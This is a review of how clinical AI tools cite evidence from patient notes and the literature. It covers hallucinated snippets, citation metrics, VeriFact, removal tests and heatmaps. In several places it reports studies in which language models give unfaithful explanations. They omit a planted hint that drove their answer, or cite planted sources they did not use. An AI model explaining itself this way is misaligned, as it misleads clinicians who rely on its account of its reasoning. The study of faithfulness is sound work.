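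Language models learn which words tend to occur together, so a model asked to explain why a patient is at risk of a disease will probably tend to cite the usual features of that disease, even when they aren't in the patient's notes. Its mistakes will therefore tend to favour the diagnosis that the radiologist already suspects. This makes them more dangerous than random errors, which she would often notice because they didn't fit the case.

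Invented evidence also takes longer to check than real evidence. A radiologist can confirm a real snippet by finding one matching sentence, but may have to read the whole note to reject an invented one. Ahsan and colleagues used software to highlight the sentences closest in meaning to each snippet, but it missed many true matches, so a missing highlight didn't show that a snippet was invented. When Flan-T5 or Mistral-Instruct generated the claim that a patient was taking "a lot of medications that can cause small vessel disease", a radiologist had to go through the note before concluding that it mentioned no such drugs.

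### Using the model's confidence to filter inventions

A language model assigns a probability to each word as it writes. Ahsan and colleagues combined these probabilities into one confidence score per snippet, adjusted for length, and found that invented snippets usually scored lower than real ones. They measured the difference with the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen real snippet scores higher than a randomly chosen invented one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect separation. The AUC was above 0.9 for both models.

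Software could therefore hide any snippet that scores below a chosen cut-off. Suppose the model invented 50 of 1,000 snippets. With an AUC of about 0.9, a typical cut-off might remove 35 of the invented snippets and 95 of the 950 real ones. The share of invented snippets among those left would fall from 5% to under 2%. But the radiologist would lose nearly three real snippets for every invented one removed, without knowing which real ones were hidden.

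The result also depends on very few invented snippets. The reported rates imply about 17 from Flan-T5 and 7 from Mistral-Instruct, while counts elsewhere in the paper seem to add up to 10 and 8. A handful of invented snippets given high confidence would therefore have lowered the AUC noticeably. A hospital would also have to choose its cut-off using one set of patients and test it on another.

### Evidence that is true but barely relevant

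A snippet can be real and medically correct but still of little use. For a suspected intracranial haemorrhage, one model's evidence was that the patient had undergone several heart operations. The radiologists saw a connection, because such a patient may well take anticoagulants, but graded it as weak. For suspected intracranial hypotension, or low pressure inside the skull, a model's evidence was that the patient had a shunt, a tube that drains fluid from the brain. A shunt can drain too much, though most patients with one don't have this problem.

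Ahsan and colleagues observe that such evidence may be epidemiologically correct but still not help with an individual patient. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of patients like this one are bleeding. A fact that raises the odds by a fifth moves the risk to 2.4%, which would hardly change how anyone reads the scan, whereas one that multiplies the odds by five moves it to about 9%.

Language models seem to have difficulty distinguishing weak evidence from useful evidence. The automatic judge agreed with the radiologists reasonably well when weak evidence counted as relevant. When the team counted it as irrelevant, agreement on individual risk factors and signs fell by 2 to 15 points, depending on the method and the dataset. The radiologists' own distinction between weak and useful evidence is partly subjective, so no relevance score can be exact.

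### Citation precision and recall

Researchers now usually score sourced text on citation precision, the share of cited passages that are relevant, and citation recall, the share of relevant passages that the text cites. *MedCite* (2025), a system for adding citations to medical answers, reports both.

In an invented example, a patient's notes contain six sentences, and a radiologist who suspects a haemorrhage has marked the relevant ones. A model writes this summary: "She had recent posterior fossa surgery (sentence 1) and takes an anticoagulant (sentence 2). She has high blood pressure (sentence 5)."

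| | Sentence in the notes | Relevant? | Cited? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Posterior fossa surgery nine days ago | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Restarted anticoagulant this morning | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Fell last night and hit her head | Yes | No |
| 4 | Very low count of platelets, which help blood to clot | Yes | No |
| 5 | Blood pressure 124/76 on arrival | No | Yes |
| 6 | Allergic to penicillin | No | No |

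The summary cites three sentences, and two of them are relevant, so its precision is 2/3, or 67%. It cites two of the four relevant sentences, so its recall is 2/4, or 50%. Researchers often combine precision and recall in an F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 57% here.

A radiologist who opened all three links would notice the low precision, because the blood pressure was normal, but she would miss the low recall, because no link leads to the fall or the low platelet count.

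Both measures also leave out claims without a citation, so adding an uncited "She drinks heavily" to the summary wouldn't change its scores. They don't check the wording either, so a sentence can misreport a passage and still get full credit for citing it.

### Answers that cite numbered sentences

Flan-T5 and Mistral-Instruct are now several generations old. ArchEHR-QA, a public competition in answering questions from patient records, provides better evidence on recent models. *Overview of the ArchEHR-QA 2025 Shared Task on Grounded Question Answering* (Soni, Gayen and Demner-Fushman, 2025) describes its first year, when 29 teams submitted 75 systems. Each system received an excerpt from hospital notes, with numbered sentences, and a question based on one that a patient or relative had posted online. It had to answer in at most 75 words and cite the sentences it relied on.

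Annotators had labelled every sentence as essential, supplementary or not relevant. Only essential sentences count as correct citations under strict scoring, while supplementary ones also count under lenient scoring. The best strict F1 score in 2025 was 58.8%, from a system with 49.6% precision and 72.0% recall. For comparison, Soni and colleagues gave the language model Llama 3.3 70B a simple prompt, and it reached 65.3% precision but only 32.8% recall, because it cited few sentences but chose them fairly well.

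A sample answer on the website of BioNLP's *ArchEHR-QA 2025* competition cites the right sentence for a wrong claim. The claim, addressed to a man's family, is that his aneurysm "was caused by the rupture" of an aneurysm, and the cited sentence is about the emergency repair of a ruptured aneurysm. The aneurysm came first and then ruptured, so the claim reverses cause and effect. Citation scoring compares only sentence numbers and would not detect this error.

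*Neural at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026) describes two tasks that the 2026 competition scored separately. In evidence identification, a system must pick the smallest set of note sentences needed to answer the question. In evidence alignment, it receives a clinician's answer and must link each sentence of it to the supporting sentences in the notes. *HealthNLP_Retrievers at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (Hosen, Hussein and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best F1 scores were 63.7% for identification and 81.5% for alignment.

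Models are thus much better at finding support for a given statement than at deciding which facts matter. Of the results here, the alignment scores come closest to estimating how often a modern citation is sound. *UIC-AIHealth4All at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (Arvan, Haeri and colleagues, 2026) reports precision of 82% to 88% and recall of 71% to 78% among the teams it compares. Roughly one in seven of the systems' links was therefore absent from the clinicians' answer key, and the systems missed about a quarter of the links in the key.

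Arvan and colleagues instructed their model to avoid four common mistakes: citing background sentences instead of the one that states the fact, leaving out a citation when two claims share a source, citing a sentence for a conclusion that no single sentence contains, and citing a heading or checklist. Background citations are mostly a nuisance. The unsupported conclusion is more serious because the linked sentence is real and on the right topic, so a hurried reader may accept the conclusion.

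To identify evidence, the system used two OpenAI models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which drafted answers before choosing the evidence. The models classed a sentence as essential only if the drafts would lose their support without it. Seven versions of the system voted, and a sentence needed at least four votes. This method placed third, with an F1 score of 62.9%. If the drafts are wrong, though, the system will look for sentences that support a wrong answer.

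When a system scores in the low sixties, much of the shortfall comes from disagreement about which sentences are essential, so the score does not mean that more than a third of the evidence was useless. Under lenient scoring, the precision of Arvan and colleagues' system rose from 59.3% to 74.3%, and that of Hosen and colleagues' system from 58.4% to 75.7%. The answer key is also unstable. After the 2025 organisers reconciled their annotators' labels, the top-scoring system's strict F1 score fell from 60.5% to 50.1%, though its output had not changed.

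The competition is too easy in another respect. The test excerpts in 2025 averaged about 380 words, and a quarter of the sentences were essential. The median record of a patient arriving at the Wisconsin emergency departments was about 150 times as long, and in the Boston records only about 2% of sentences were relevant to a given diagnosis. Scores would probably be lower if the systems had to search entire records. The questions also differ from a radiologist's, because families mostly asked why doctors had done something rather than whether a disease was present.

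Some failures come from the software around the model. The system that Hosen and colleagues built used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and if the service blocked a request or returned a badly formatted reply, the system selected the first three sentences of the note as evidence. This keeps a competition entry running, but in a hospital it would point a radiologist to sentences that had not been chosen for relevance. Arvan and colleagues found eight cases, all with sensitive clinical content, in which a model persistently refused to answer. A clinical tool would need to display such a failure clearly, so that nobody mistakes it for a search that found no evidence.

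Privacy also limits the choice of model. Most of the strongest models run on their makers' computers, which restricted Ahsan and colleagues to small ones. *sebis at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026) tested what a single laptop could do without sending notes elsewhere.

### Checking a summary against the whole record

A second model can check what the first one wrote. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, built a system that does this for summaries of hospital stays. It has three steps:

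1. A language model splits the summary into separate statements, such as "The patient has a history of COPD" (a chronic lung disease).
2. For each statement, search software retrieves up to 50 of the most relevant facts from the patient's notes, with the date and type of each note.
3. A language model compares the statement with those facts and labels it "supported", "not supported" or "not addressed". It also gives a reason.

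"Not supported" covers contradictions and statements that are only partly true. "Not addressed" means the record doesn't mention the matter, so the statement may be an invention or new information.

In one example, a model had summarised the hospital stay of a 77-year-old man with an infected bile duct. VeriFact split the summary into 30 statements and labelled 27 as supported. According to the summary, doctors had put the man on a breathing tube because his septic shock was getting worse. According to the nursing notes, he had the tube for a procedure and staff removed it soon afterwards. This kind of mistake is hard to notice because the shock and the tube were both real, and only the connection between them was wrong. VeriFact also flagged a history of heart muscle disease and an episode of vomiting because it could find neither in the notes.

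To test VeriFact, 25 clinicians spent 1,618 hours labelling 13,290 statements about 100 patients. Three clinicians labelled each statement, and the majority label became the reference answer. On summaries written by a language model, VeriFact's labels matched the reference for 92.7% of whole sentences and 88.8% of single claims. Clinicians agreed with each other on 84.7% of the sentences and 88.5% of the claims.

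Chung and colleagues suggest that VeriFact does this task better than the average clinician, but their comparison favours the software. They measured how often VeriFact agreed with the clinicians' majority vote, which cancels out individual errors, but how often clinicians agreed with each other. A single clinician would probably also agree more often with the majority than with one colleague.

The overall figures also don't show how hard it is to judge the statements that matter most. Most statements in the model-written summaries were supported, and the clinicians readily agreed about those. Agreement fell to between 31% and 34% for statements that at least one clinician had marked "not supported". Part of that drop is automatic, since a single dissenting vote put a statement in this group. But it still suggests that doctors often disagree about whether a doubtful statement is wrong, which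 limits how well anyone can measure a machine's ability to find errors.

VeriFact did worse on summaries written by doctors, who knew things that weren't in the available notes. With the two negative labels combined, it agreed with the reference on about 79% of statements. It may therefore wrongly flag corrections that a doctor makes to a model's draft from her own knowledge of the patient.

Splitting text into single claims can introduce mistakes. *FactEHR* (Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) calls this step fact decomposition and treats it as a core part of checking clinical text. One VeriFact summary listed tests that together had ruled out several conditions, including an infection around the eye. The software turned this into the claim that an ultrasound scan of the heart had shown no eye infection, which such a scan cannot detect.

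VeriFact also can't detect what a summary leaves out, and it treats everything in the record as true. If forty copied notes list an anticoagulant that a doctor has stopped, the system may well confirm that the patient takes it. A statement labelled "supported" therefore agrees with the retrieved notes but may still be wrong about the patient.

In the main VeriFact results, Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the summaries and judged them. A model may miss the kind of mistake it tends to make, so a different judge would be a better test. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) have since released the judgements of several other models, including versions of Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1, in *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC*. Researchers can now compare these judgements with the clinicians' labels.

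### When the source is a medical publication

A model that cites the literature has to find a relevant publication and report it correctly. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested both in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, using a system called SourceCheckup. They asked five leading models 1,200 medical questions and collected more than 40,000 pairs of statements and sources. GPT-4 then judged whether each source supported its statement. It agreed with a panel of doctors about relevance 88% of the time, which is good enough to compare models but not to settle whether a particular citation is sound.

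The published version, *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), concludes that the models had significant limitations in producing trustworthy references. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, which reviews this work, adds that a working link did not guarantee that an answer was fully supported, even when the model looked up documents before answering.

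The longer an answer is, the harder it is to support every statement in it. If each statement has a 95% chance of being supported, and the chances are independent, an answer with ten statements is fully supported only about 60% of the time. A developer could truthfully advertise the 95% even though about two in five of the answers a doctor reads would contain an unsupported statement.

A reader also has to check whether a cited publication applies to this patient, which is mostly not a concern with the patient's own notes. *When fluency outpaces provenance* lists the study's design, date and population among the things a reader should consider. For the patient with recent posterior fossa surgery, a model might cite a real paper and correctly report how often people bleed after brain operations. If everyone in that study had stopped taking anticoagulants before surgery, the figure would probably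 be too low for a patient who took one this morning.

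## How can a risk score be built from the evidence it shows?

Software can calculate a risk from the evidence it finds in the notes, or calculate it some other way and look for supporting text afterwards. Both methods can produce the same screen, but they differ when a radiologist discovers that a cited fact is out of date. If the software calculated the score from the evidence, she can remove that fact and see how far the risk falls. Otherwise, removing it changes nothing, and she can't tell how much of the warning is still justified.

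A tool for children's wards in Wisconsin adds evidence to its alerts after the risk score is calculated. The alerts come from pCART (pediatric Calculated Assessment of Risk and Triage), which predicts transfers to intensive care up to 12 hours ahead. According to *Early prediction of unplanned critical care transfers in children*, pCART uses the child's age, vital signs and laboratory results. It doesn't use the clinical notes. *Explaining alerts from a pediatric risk prediction model using clinical text* (2025) describes a second model, developed on records from 39,406 admissions, that uses the notes from the 12 hours before each pCART score to predict whether pCART raised an alert. It highlights the phrases that mattered most to its own prediction, such as "rapid breathing", "grunting", "distension" and "fall risk".

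The second model distinguished alerts from non-alerts fairly well, with a c-statistic (AUC) of 0.805. The notes therefore contain much of the same information as the measurements, but the highlighted words played no part in the alert. Deleting "grunting" from the notes would not change the pCART score. This may not matter to a nurse on her way to the bedside, since a child who grunts with each breath needs attention anyway, but it would matter if a mistyped laboratory value had triggered the alert. The second model would still highlight the most worrying phrases in the notes, and the nurse could easily mistake them for the cause of the alert.

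### Four designs

McInerney and colleagues wanted the score to come from the evidence itself. They compare four ways of turning notes into a risk.

| Design | What goes into the score | What a reader can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Black box | All the text at once | Only the score |
| Relevance weights | Sentences copied from the notes | How much weight each sentence received |
| Logistic regression on inferred features | A language model's answers to a fixed list of questions | How much each answer raises or lowers the risk, which is the same for every patient |
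| Neural additive model | Snippets that a language model extracts or writes | How much each snippet raises or lowers this patient's risk |

The 2020 system from Boston, which ranked sentences by how well they predicted a later diagnosis, used relevance weights. Because such weights are always positive, "no sign of bleeding" and "fresh bleeding" could both receive a large one, and the reader would have to guess whether each had raised or lowered the predicted risk.

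Logistic regression shows whether each piece of evidence raises or lowers the risk score. A language model answers questions such as "Does the patient take an anticoagulant?" with a number, and the regression multiplies each number by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results. But a drug restarted this morning may count the same as one taken safely for ten years, and a fact that none of the questions cover can't affect the score.

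The neural additive model keeps the free text and gives each snippet its own positive or negative score. The score depends on the wording, so "restarted anticoagulant this morning" can score higher than "long-term anticoagulant, stable".

### How the additive model calculates a risk

McInerney and colleagues tested the design on intensive care records, with three diagnoses: cancer, pneumonia and pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs). Flan-T5 XXL first uses the two-step prompts described earlier to search each note for the diagnoses and for risk factors that a clinician listed, such as a fever or trouble swallowing for pneumonia. ClinicalBERT, a smaller language model trained on hospital notes, then uses each snippet, the search term that produced it and the age of the note in days to calculate one score per diagnosis.

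The scores are in units of log odds. If a disease has probability *p*, its log odds are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which is 0 at 50% and negative below that. The model averages the scores of all *n* snippets and adds the average to the log odds of the disease's prevalence, meaning the share of patients who have it:

log odds = ln(prevalence / (1 − prevalence)) + (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ) / *n*

The last step converts the log odds back into a risk:

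risk = 1 / (1 + exp(−log odds))

In this invented example, 10% of patients have the disease. Snippet A scores +1.5, snippet B scores −0.5, and snippet C, which is irrelevant, scores 0.

| Snippets | Average score | Log odds | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | −2.20 | 10% |
| A | +1.50 | −0.70 | 33% |
| B | −0.50 | −2.70 | 6% |
| A and B | +0.50 | −1.70 | 15% |
| A, B and C | +0.33 | −1.86 | 13% |

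Anyone with a calculator can reproduce these figures. A radiologist who finds that snippet A is out of date can delete it and see the risk fall from 15% with A and B to 6% with B alone.

The last row shows a drawback of averaging. Snippet C contains no information about the disease, but including it lowers the risk score from 15% to 13% because the other two snippets then count for less. A patient with a long record full of irrelevant snippets will tend to get a score close to the average risk.

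Averaging can also lower the risk score when a patient has a second warning sign. Suppose recent surgery scores +1.5 and the anticoagulant scores +1.0. Surgery alone gives a risk of 33%, but the two together give 28%, although a radiologist would worry more about a patient with both. Adding the scores, as neural additive models usually do, would give 58%. Adding is also correct in probability theory if the two facts are independent both among patients with the disease and among those without it.

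McInerney and colleagues averaged the scores because this worked better when the number of snippets varied between patients. Copied text is probably part of the reason. If forty notes repeat a sentence that scores +0.5, adding the scores gives +20 and a risk of almost 100%, while averaging them gives +0.5. Repetition still distorts an average, though. Forty copies of snippet A and one of snippet B give a risk of 32% instead of 15%, so a single correction would have little effect on the risk.

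The trained model's scores for individual snippets looked too large, and McInerney and colleagues suspect that high scores for strong snippets were partly offsetting the dilution from the many that contributed nothing. They therefore told the clinicians who tested the system to focus mainly on whether a snippet raised or lowered the risk. A display that shows "33% from this snippet alone" would deserve the same caution.

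The model also leaves out interactions between snippets, because it scores each one separately. An anticoagulant is more dangerous nine days after brain surgery than nine years after it, but the anticoagulant's score can't depend on a surgery date in another snippet. This restriction makes it possible to say exactly how much each snippet contributed.

Because the score keeps the prevalence separate, a hospital where only 2% of patients have the disease can change that one number, and snippets A and B then give a risk of about 3% instead of 15%. This assumes that each snippet means the same thing in the new hospital.

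### Which snippets the reader sees

A record can produce far more snippets than anyone has time to read, so the software shows the most influential ones first. It ranks snippets by squaring each one's scores for the three diagnoses and averaging the squares. Evidence against a disease can also be useful, so squaring is used to make a score of −1.5 count as much as +1.5. It also favours snippets with strong evidence about one disease over those with weak evidence about several. A snippet scoring +1.5 for pneumonia and 0 for the other two gets 0.75, while one scoring +0.6 for all three gets 0.36. Plain averages of the scores would reverse the order, at 0.5 and 0.6.

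The radiologist therefore sees only part of the calculation. The clinicians in the experiment looked at about three snippets per patient and never more than ten, but the model's predictions got worse when the researchers limited it to fewer than 20. If a radiologist rejects the top snippet, she can't work out what the risk would be without it from the others on her screen, so the software would have to recalculate it.

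### Learning from what doctors wrote later

The diagnosis codes used to train the 2020 system are unsuitable for learning the scores because they are recorded at the end of a stay and don't show when the diagnosis became clear. A model trained on them could learn from notes that already state the diagnosis. McInerney and colleagues instead split each patient's record at a random date and used Flan-T5 to extract diagnoses from the later notes. Flan-T5 determined whether a note contained a confident diagnosis, wrote out the diagnosis, and converted it into a list of terms. Software then matched the terms to the three diseases.

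With an early version of these prompts, the model sometimes listed pneumonia when the note had ruled it out. The researchers fixed this by adding the option to write "none". They also removed the diagnosis on admission from each note, because it often turned out to be wrong. With the final version, clinicians confirmed roughly 80% or more of the labels for each disease.

That check covered only the labels the model had produced, so it could not reveal diagnoses the model had overlooked. A more serious problem for a tool meant to reduce diagnostic error is that if doctors never recognised a patient's pneumonia, no later note mentions it, and the training data count the patient as healthy. The model can learn to predict what doctors will eventually write, which may help with late diagnoses, but it has no examples of the diagnoses they missed altogether.

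### What four clinicians made of the evidence

Four clinicians on the research team tested the system on 24 intensive care cases. They skimmed the record for a few minutes and rated each disease as unlikely, somewhat likely or very likely. They then saw the predicted risks and the snippets, one at a time, and could change their ratings at the end.

The clinicians rated 37.8% of the full system's snippets as useful or very useful. The figure was 24.2% for a simpler version that ordered the same snippets by the language model's confidence when generating them, and 25.6% for one that scored the last 1,000 sentences of the record instead of snippets written by a language model.

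Each figure comes from only about 55 snippets, and the clinicians differed a lot. One found 5% of the snippets useful with the confidence ordering and 31% with the full system. Another found 50% useful with the confidence ordering and 36% with the full system. The other two preferred the full system, so its advantage is probably real, but the size of that advantage is very uncertain.

The additive model's AUC was close to that of the best black box: 0.795 against 0.796 with all the sentences in the record, and 0.733 against 0.740 with only the language model's snippets. But at the cut-off the researchers used, the additive model identified fewer of the patients who went on to receive a diagnosis, 20.5% against 28.8% with all the sentences and 15.0% against 22.7% with the snippets. A lower cut-off would identify more of them but produce more false alarms.

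Replacing the full text with snippets caused the larger loss, lowering the additive model's AUC from 0.795 to 0.733. A hospital would lose some accuracy in exchange for evidence that clinicians find more useful.

Clinicians changed a rating in seven of 58 reviews. In two of them, they raised their estimate for a disease that later notes confirmed. Both came from the version that ordered snippets by confidence, so they aren't evidence for the additive model's ranking. In one of these two cases, a clinician moved pulmonary oedema from unlikely to somewhat likely after reading a snippet about atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) that ended "The patient is at risk of pulmonary edema." The rest of the snippet reads like an ECG report, so that sentence was probably the language model's own conclusion, which would mean the evidence included the claim it was supposed to support.

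The other five changes may not have been mistakes. In one, the full system showed a snippet about a history of chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, a blood cancer, and the clinician raised their rating of cancer from unlikely to very likely. That was reasonable, even though the software had extracted no cancer diagnosis from the later notes. The experiment had too few cases, and its labels were too unreliable, to show whether the system improves diagnosis.

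### A clear calculation from a false fact

Of the snippets from the language model, 42 contained its own wording and so needed checking for hallucinations. A clinician compared them with the notes and found five that were wholly or partly invented. The clinicians had rated three of those five as useful:

- "The patient has a bleeding colon lesion." The note said that the patient no longer had it.
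- "The patient has a history of heart failure." The note mentioned only a coronary bypass operation.
- "The patient had a brain tumor removed." The note described a pituitary adenoma, a growth that clinicians don't usually call a brain tumour.

The clinicians had skimmed the records beforehand, and they reported having already seen four of the five invented facts there. McInerney and colleagues think this is because some of the facts had been true of the patient at another time. Skimming the record therefore did little to help the clinicians spot invented facts, and a claim that was once true may be especially hard to catch.

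The additive model scores an invented snippet like any other. If the bleeding colon lesion were snippet A in the example, the software would display a risk of 15% and show how it reached that figure, although the true evidence supported only 6%. A reader can see how the snippets add up to the score, but not how the software got the snippets from the note or why ClinicalBERT gave a snippet +1.5.

### Removing the evidence to see what changes

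For the additive model, arithmetic is enough to show whether a piece of evidence mattered. Checking this for most language models requires deleting the cited passage, running the model again and comparing the answers.

*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) gives a common way to score the comparison:

influence of a passage = ln(probability of the answer with all passages) − ln(probability of the same answer without this passage)

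If removing the operation note cuts the probability of "high risk" from 80% to 20%, the note's influence is ln(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.4. If the probability stays at 80%, the influence is 0. The model may then have relied on another passage or on something it learned in training, such as that anticoagulants promote bleeding. Without the patient's record, it could only guess whether this patient takes one.

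Testing every passage this way takes one extra run per passage. The median patient arriving at the Wisconsin emergency departments had 359 notes on file, so each prediction would need 359 extra runs. *SelfCite* (2025) describes ContextCite, a method that needs fewer runs. It removes random groups of sentences and uses the results to estimate how much each sentence contributed. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) proves that the number of runs can depend on the precision required instead of the length of the text, provided the model's behaviour is stable in a certain mathematical sense.

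### Correct citations that the model did not use

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) describes how a citation can support an answer without being faithful to how the model produced it. A model may answer from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then cite a document because it matches that answer. The citation is correct, but the document had no causal effect on the answer. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation.

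To look for this, the researchers first had Command R+, a model built to answer from documents with citations, answer a set of ordinary questions. They then copied a few words from each answer into another document and asked again. Adding the words "Emperor penguin" to a document about something else shouldn't make it a source. When the same statement reappeared in the rerun, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time if it was a random one, and 57% of the time if it was a relevant document that the model had not cited before.

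The 57% means only that this model often switched to a planted source when that source was on a related topic, not that 57% of ordinary citations are unfaithful.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and got much lower rates. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about him. When the researchers added four words of that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the cartoon instead, although the article was still available. The model switched its citation in this way for 9% to 15% of claims on three Wikipedia-based question sets, and for 3% on web pages. The two studies differ in the model, the length of the planted text and the scoring, so neither gives a general rate for language models.

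Khan and Bhuyan also ran a control with the same changes but without the planted words. It mattered most for documents that the model already cited for a different sentence. Without planting, the model cited these in all runs, because the researchers had selected them on that basis. It cited them in 79% to 90% of runs after planting, so this high rate does not show that the planted words attracted citations.

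Training a model to answer correctly didn't make its citations more faithful. Khan and Bhuyan tested three versions of the same model, each trained to search for information with rewards for correct final answers. Two switched to planted sources about as often as the original model, and the third did so slightly more often. The reward depended on the answer, so a wrong citation didn't reduce it.

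Once the planted words are in a document, the document does contain the claim, so a model told to answer from the documents could reasonably cite it. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this and did not check individual cases by hand. Clinicians do something like planting whenever they copy old text forward in patient records, so a model may link to an old copy that contains the right words but not the current medication list.

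van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside a model for the cause. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the same question with a relevant document and with an irrelevant one, then copied parts of its internal activity from one run to the other to see which parts made it add a citation. The decision depended heavily on whether a name in the question, such as "Uganda", also appeared in the document. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the main influences.

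They also restored more than 90% of missing citations by strengthening certain components by a fifth, with almost no effect on whether the answers were correct. So in this model, citing was partly separate from answering. The experiments used short questions about single facts, and a larger model working through a patient's history might behave differently.

### Removal tests on medical questions

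*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. Each model answered and explained its reasoning step by step. For each step, the researchers then blanked out the part of the question it was based on and asked again. The answer changed for only about 10% of the steps.

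Stronger evidence comes from a second experiment, in which the researchers added a hint that pointed to a wrong option. The models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time, although they had answered about 90% of the questions correctly without the hint. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and Claude mentioned it in about half. The hint clearly caused many of these answers, so explanations that left it out were unfaithful.

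In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) ran a similar removal test with six other models and 150 exam questions. The models cited up to five clinical concepts per answer, and removing one changed the answer 23.3% of the time. One question described a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a malformed heart vessel. GPT-4o-mini cited both the facial features and the heart defect, but its answer changed only when the heart defect was removed.

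Removing a concept behind a correct answer was less likely to matter (21.2%) than removing one behind a wrong answer (39.8%). Bolla and colleagues suggest that models often reach correct answers through shortcuts and then add a plausible explanation. A simpler possibility is that an easy question may contain several clues, each sufficient alone, so removing one leaves the answer unchanged even if the model used them all. A doctor who diagnosed a stroke from a drooping face, a weak arm and slurred speech would still diagnose it with one of the three missing. Removal also had a larger effect on harder questions, which fits this explanation.

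The test can also overstate the effect of a removal. When the researchers asked the same unaltered question ten times, the models departed from their usual answer in roughly 4% to 27% of runs, so some of the changes after a removal may have been chance. Without a control in which nothing is removed, as in Khan and Bhuyan's study, nobody can tell how many.

*SAE-Audit* (Shen, 2026) used a better comparison, deleting the same amount of randomly chosen text. Its model predicts from a clinical trial's written plan whether the trial will finish or stop early. The model adds up log-odds contributions from named concepts, such as a requirement for tissue proof of cancer, and links each one to a passage. The display lists the five largest contributions and the combined effect of all the others, so a reader can see how much of the score comes from outside those five.

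Deleting the passages the additive model cited changed its prediction 2.6 times as much as deleting random ones. The ratio was 1.4 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 1.2 for GPT-5.6-terra, two large language models that explained their own predictions. For 37% of the trials, DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave exactly the same probability after all the evidence it had cited was deleted. Between 16% and 19% of the large language models' quotations could not be found in the trial plan, while the additive model copied every passage word for word.

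The advantage did not hold when the task was to estimate how many people a trial would enrol. All three models had ratios between 1.8 and 1.9 on that task. Shen's model, which gave an exact explanation, was also less accurate on all five tasks he tried than a version that gave no explanation.

These tests still fall short of what a radiologist would need. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls the experiment by Afolabi and colleagues the closest partial solution in medicine, but points out that it covers only multiple-choice questions, not free-text diagnoses or records that build up over time. Such records repeat information, so they need a different kind of removal. If three notes mention the posterior fossa surgery, deleting one may not change the risk score, and each note would then seem irrelevant. A fair test would delete the surgery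 from every note that mentions it, run the software several times, and compare the change in risk with the changes seen after deleting unrelated text of the same length and after deleting nothing.

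## How can a finding point to its place in an image?

A radiologist can check a passage from the notes by reading it, but to check most findings on a scan she has to look at the image. Three techniques can show her where to look. A heatmap colours the areas that most influenced the output of a model trained only to name findings. A detection model is trained on images in which radiologists marked the lesions, so it can draw boxes around lesions in new images. In a grounded report, the model writes a sentence for each finding, along with the coordinates of a box that shows its location.

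### How Grad-CAM computes a heatmap

Many image models are convolutional neural networks, which search an image for patterns in successive layers, from edges in the early layers to whole structures in the late ones. Each pattern detector produces a feature map, a grid of numbers recording how strongly its pattern appears in each part of the image. Grad-CAM, one of the most common heatmap methods, uses the feature maps of the last convolutional layer. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, describe these steps:

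1. The network processes the image and calculates a score for the finding, such as haemorrhage.
2. For each feature map *A*ₖ, the software works out how much the score would change if the values in the map rose slightly. It averages this over the grid to get the map's weight, *α*ₖ.
3. It multiplies every map by its weight and adds the results.
4. It sets negative totals to zero and stretches the grid over the image as a colour overlay.

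In symbols, the value of each cell is

heatmap = max(0, *α*₁*A*₁ + *α*₂*A*₂ + …)

Suppose one feature map responds to bright patches and has a weight of +0.5, while another responds to the texture of calcium and has a weight of −1. A cell with values of 4 and 0 on these maps scores 2, so the software highlights it. A cell with values of 2 and 3 scores −2, which the software displays as 0. The second cell counted against haemorrhage, but on the screen it looks the same as a cell that had no effect.

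The overlay is also coarse. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid had 14 by 14 cells. When this grid is stretched over a CT slice of 512 by 512 pixels, each cell covers about 37 by 37 pixels. That is more than a centimetre across on a typical head scan, so a small bleed could fit inside one cell. Selvaraju and colleagues note that a heatmap can easily locate a cat in a photograph without showing why the network called it a "tiger cat". They therefore propose a sharper version, Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the heatmap by the output of a more detailed method, guided backpropagation.

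### Testing whether the heatmap depends on the model

If a heatmap shows what a model learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this by replacing the network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another, starting from the output. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, so that the networks could memorise the training images but do no better than chance on new ones.

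Grad-CAM passed both tests because its heatmaps changed. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed, and their pictures barely changed when the network's weights were randomized. Adebayo and colleagues found that these pictures resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without learning from data. On a head scan, such a picture might trace the skull and the margins of the surgical site regardless of what the network had learned about blood.

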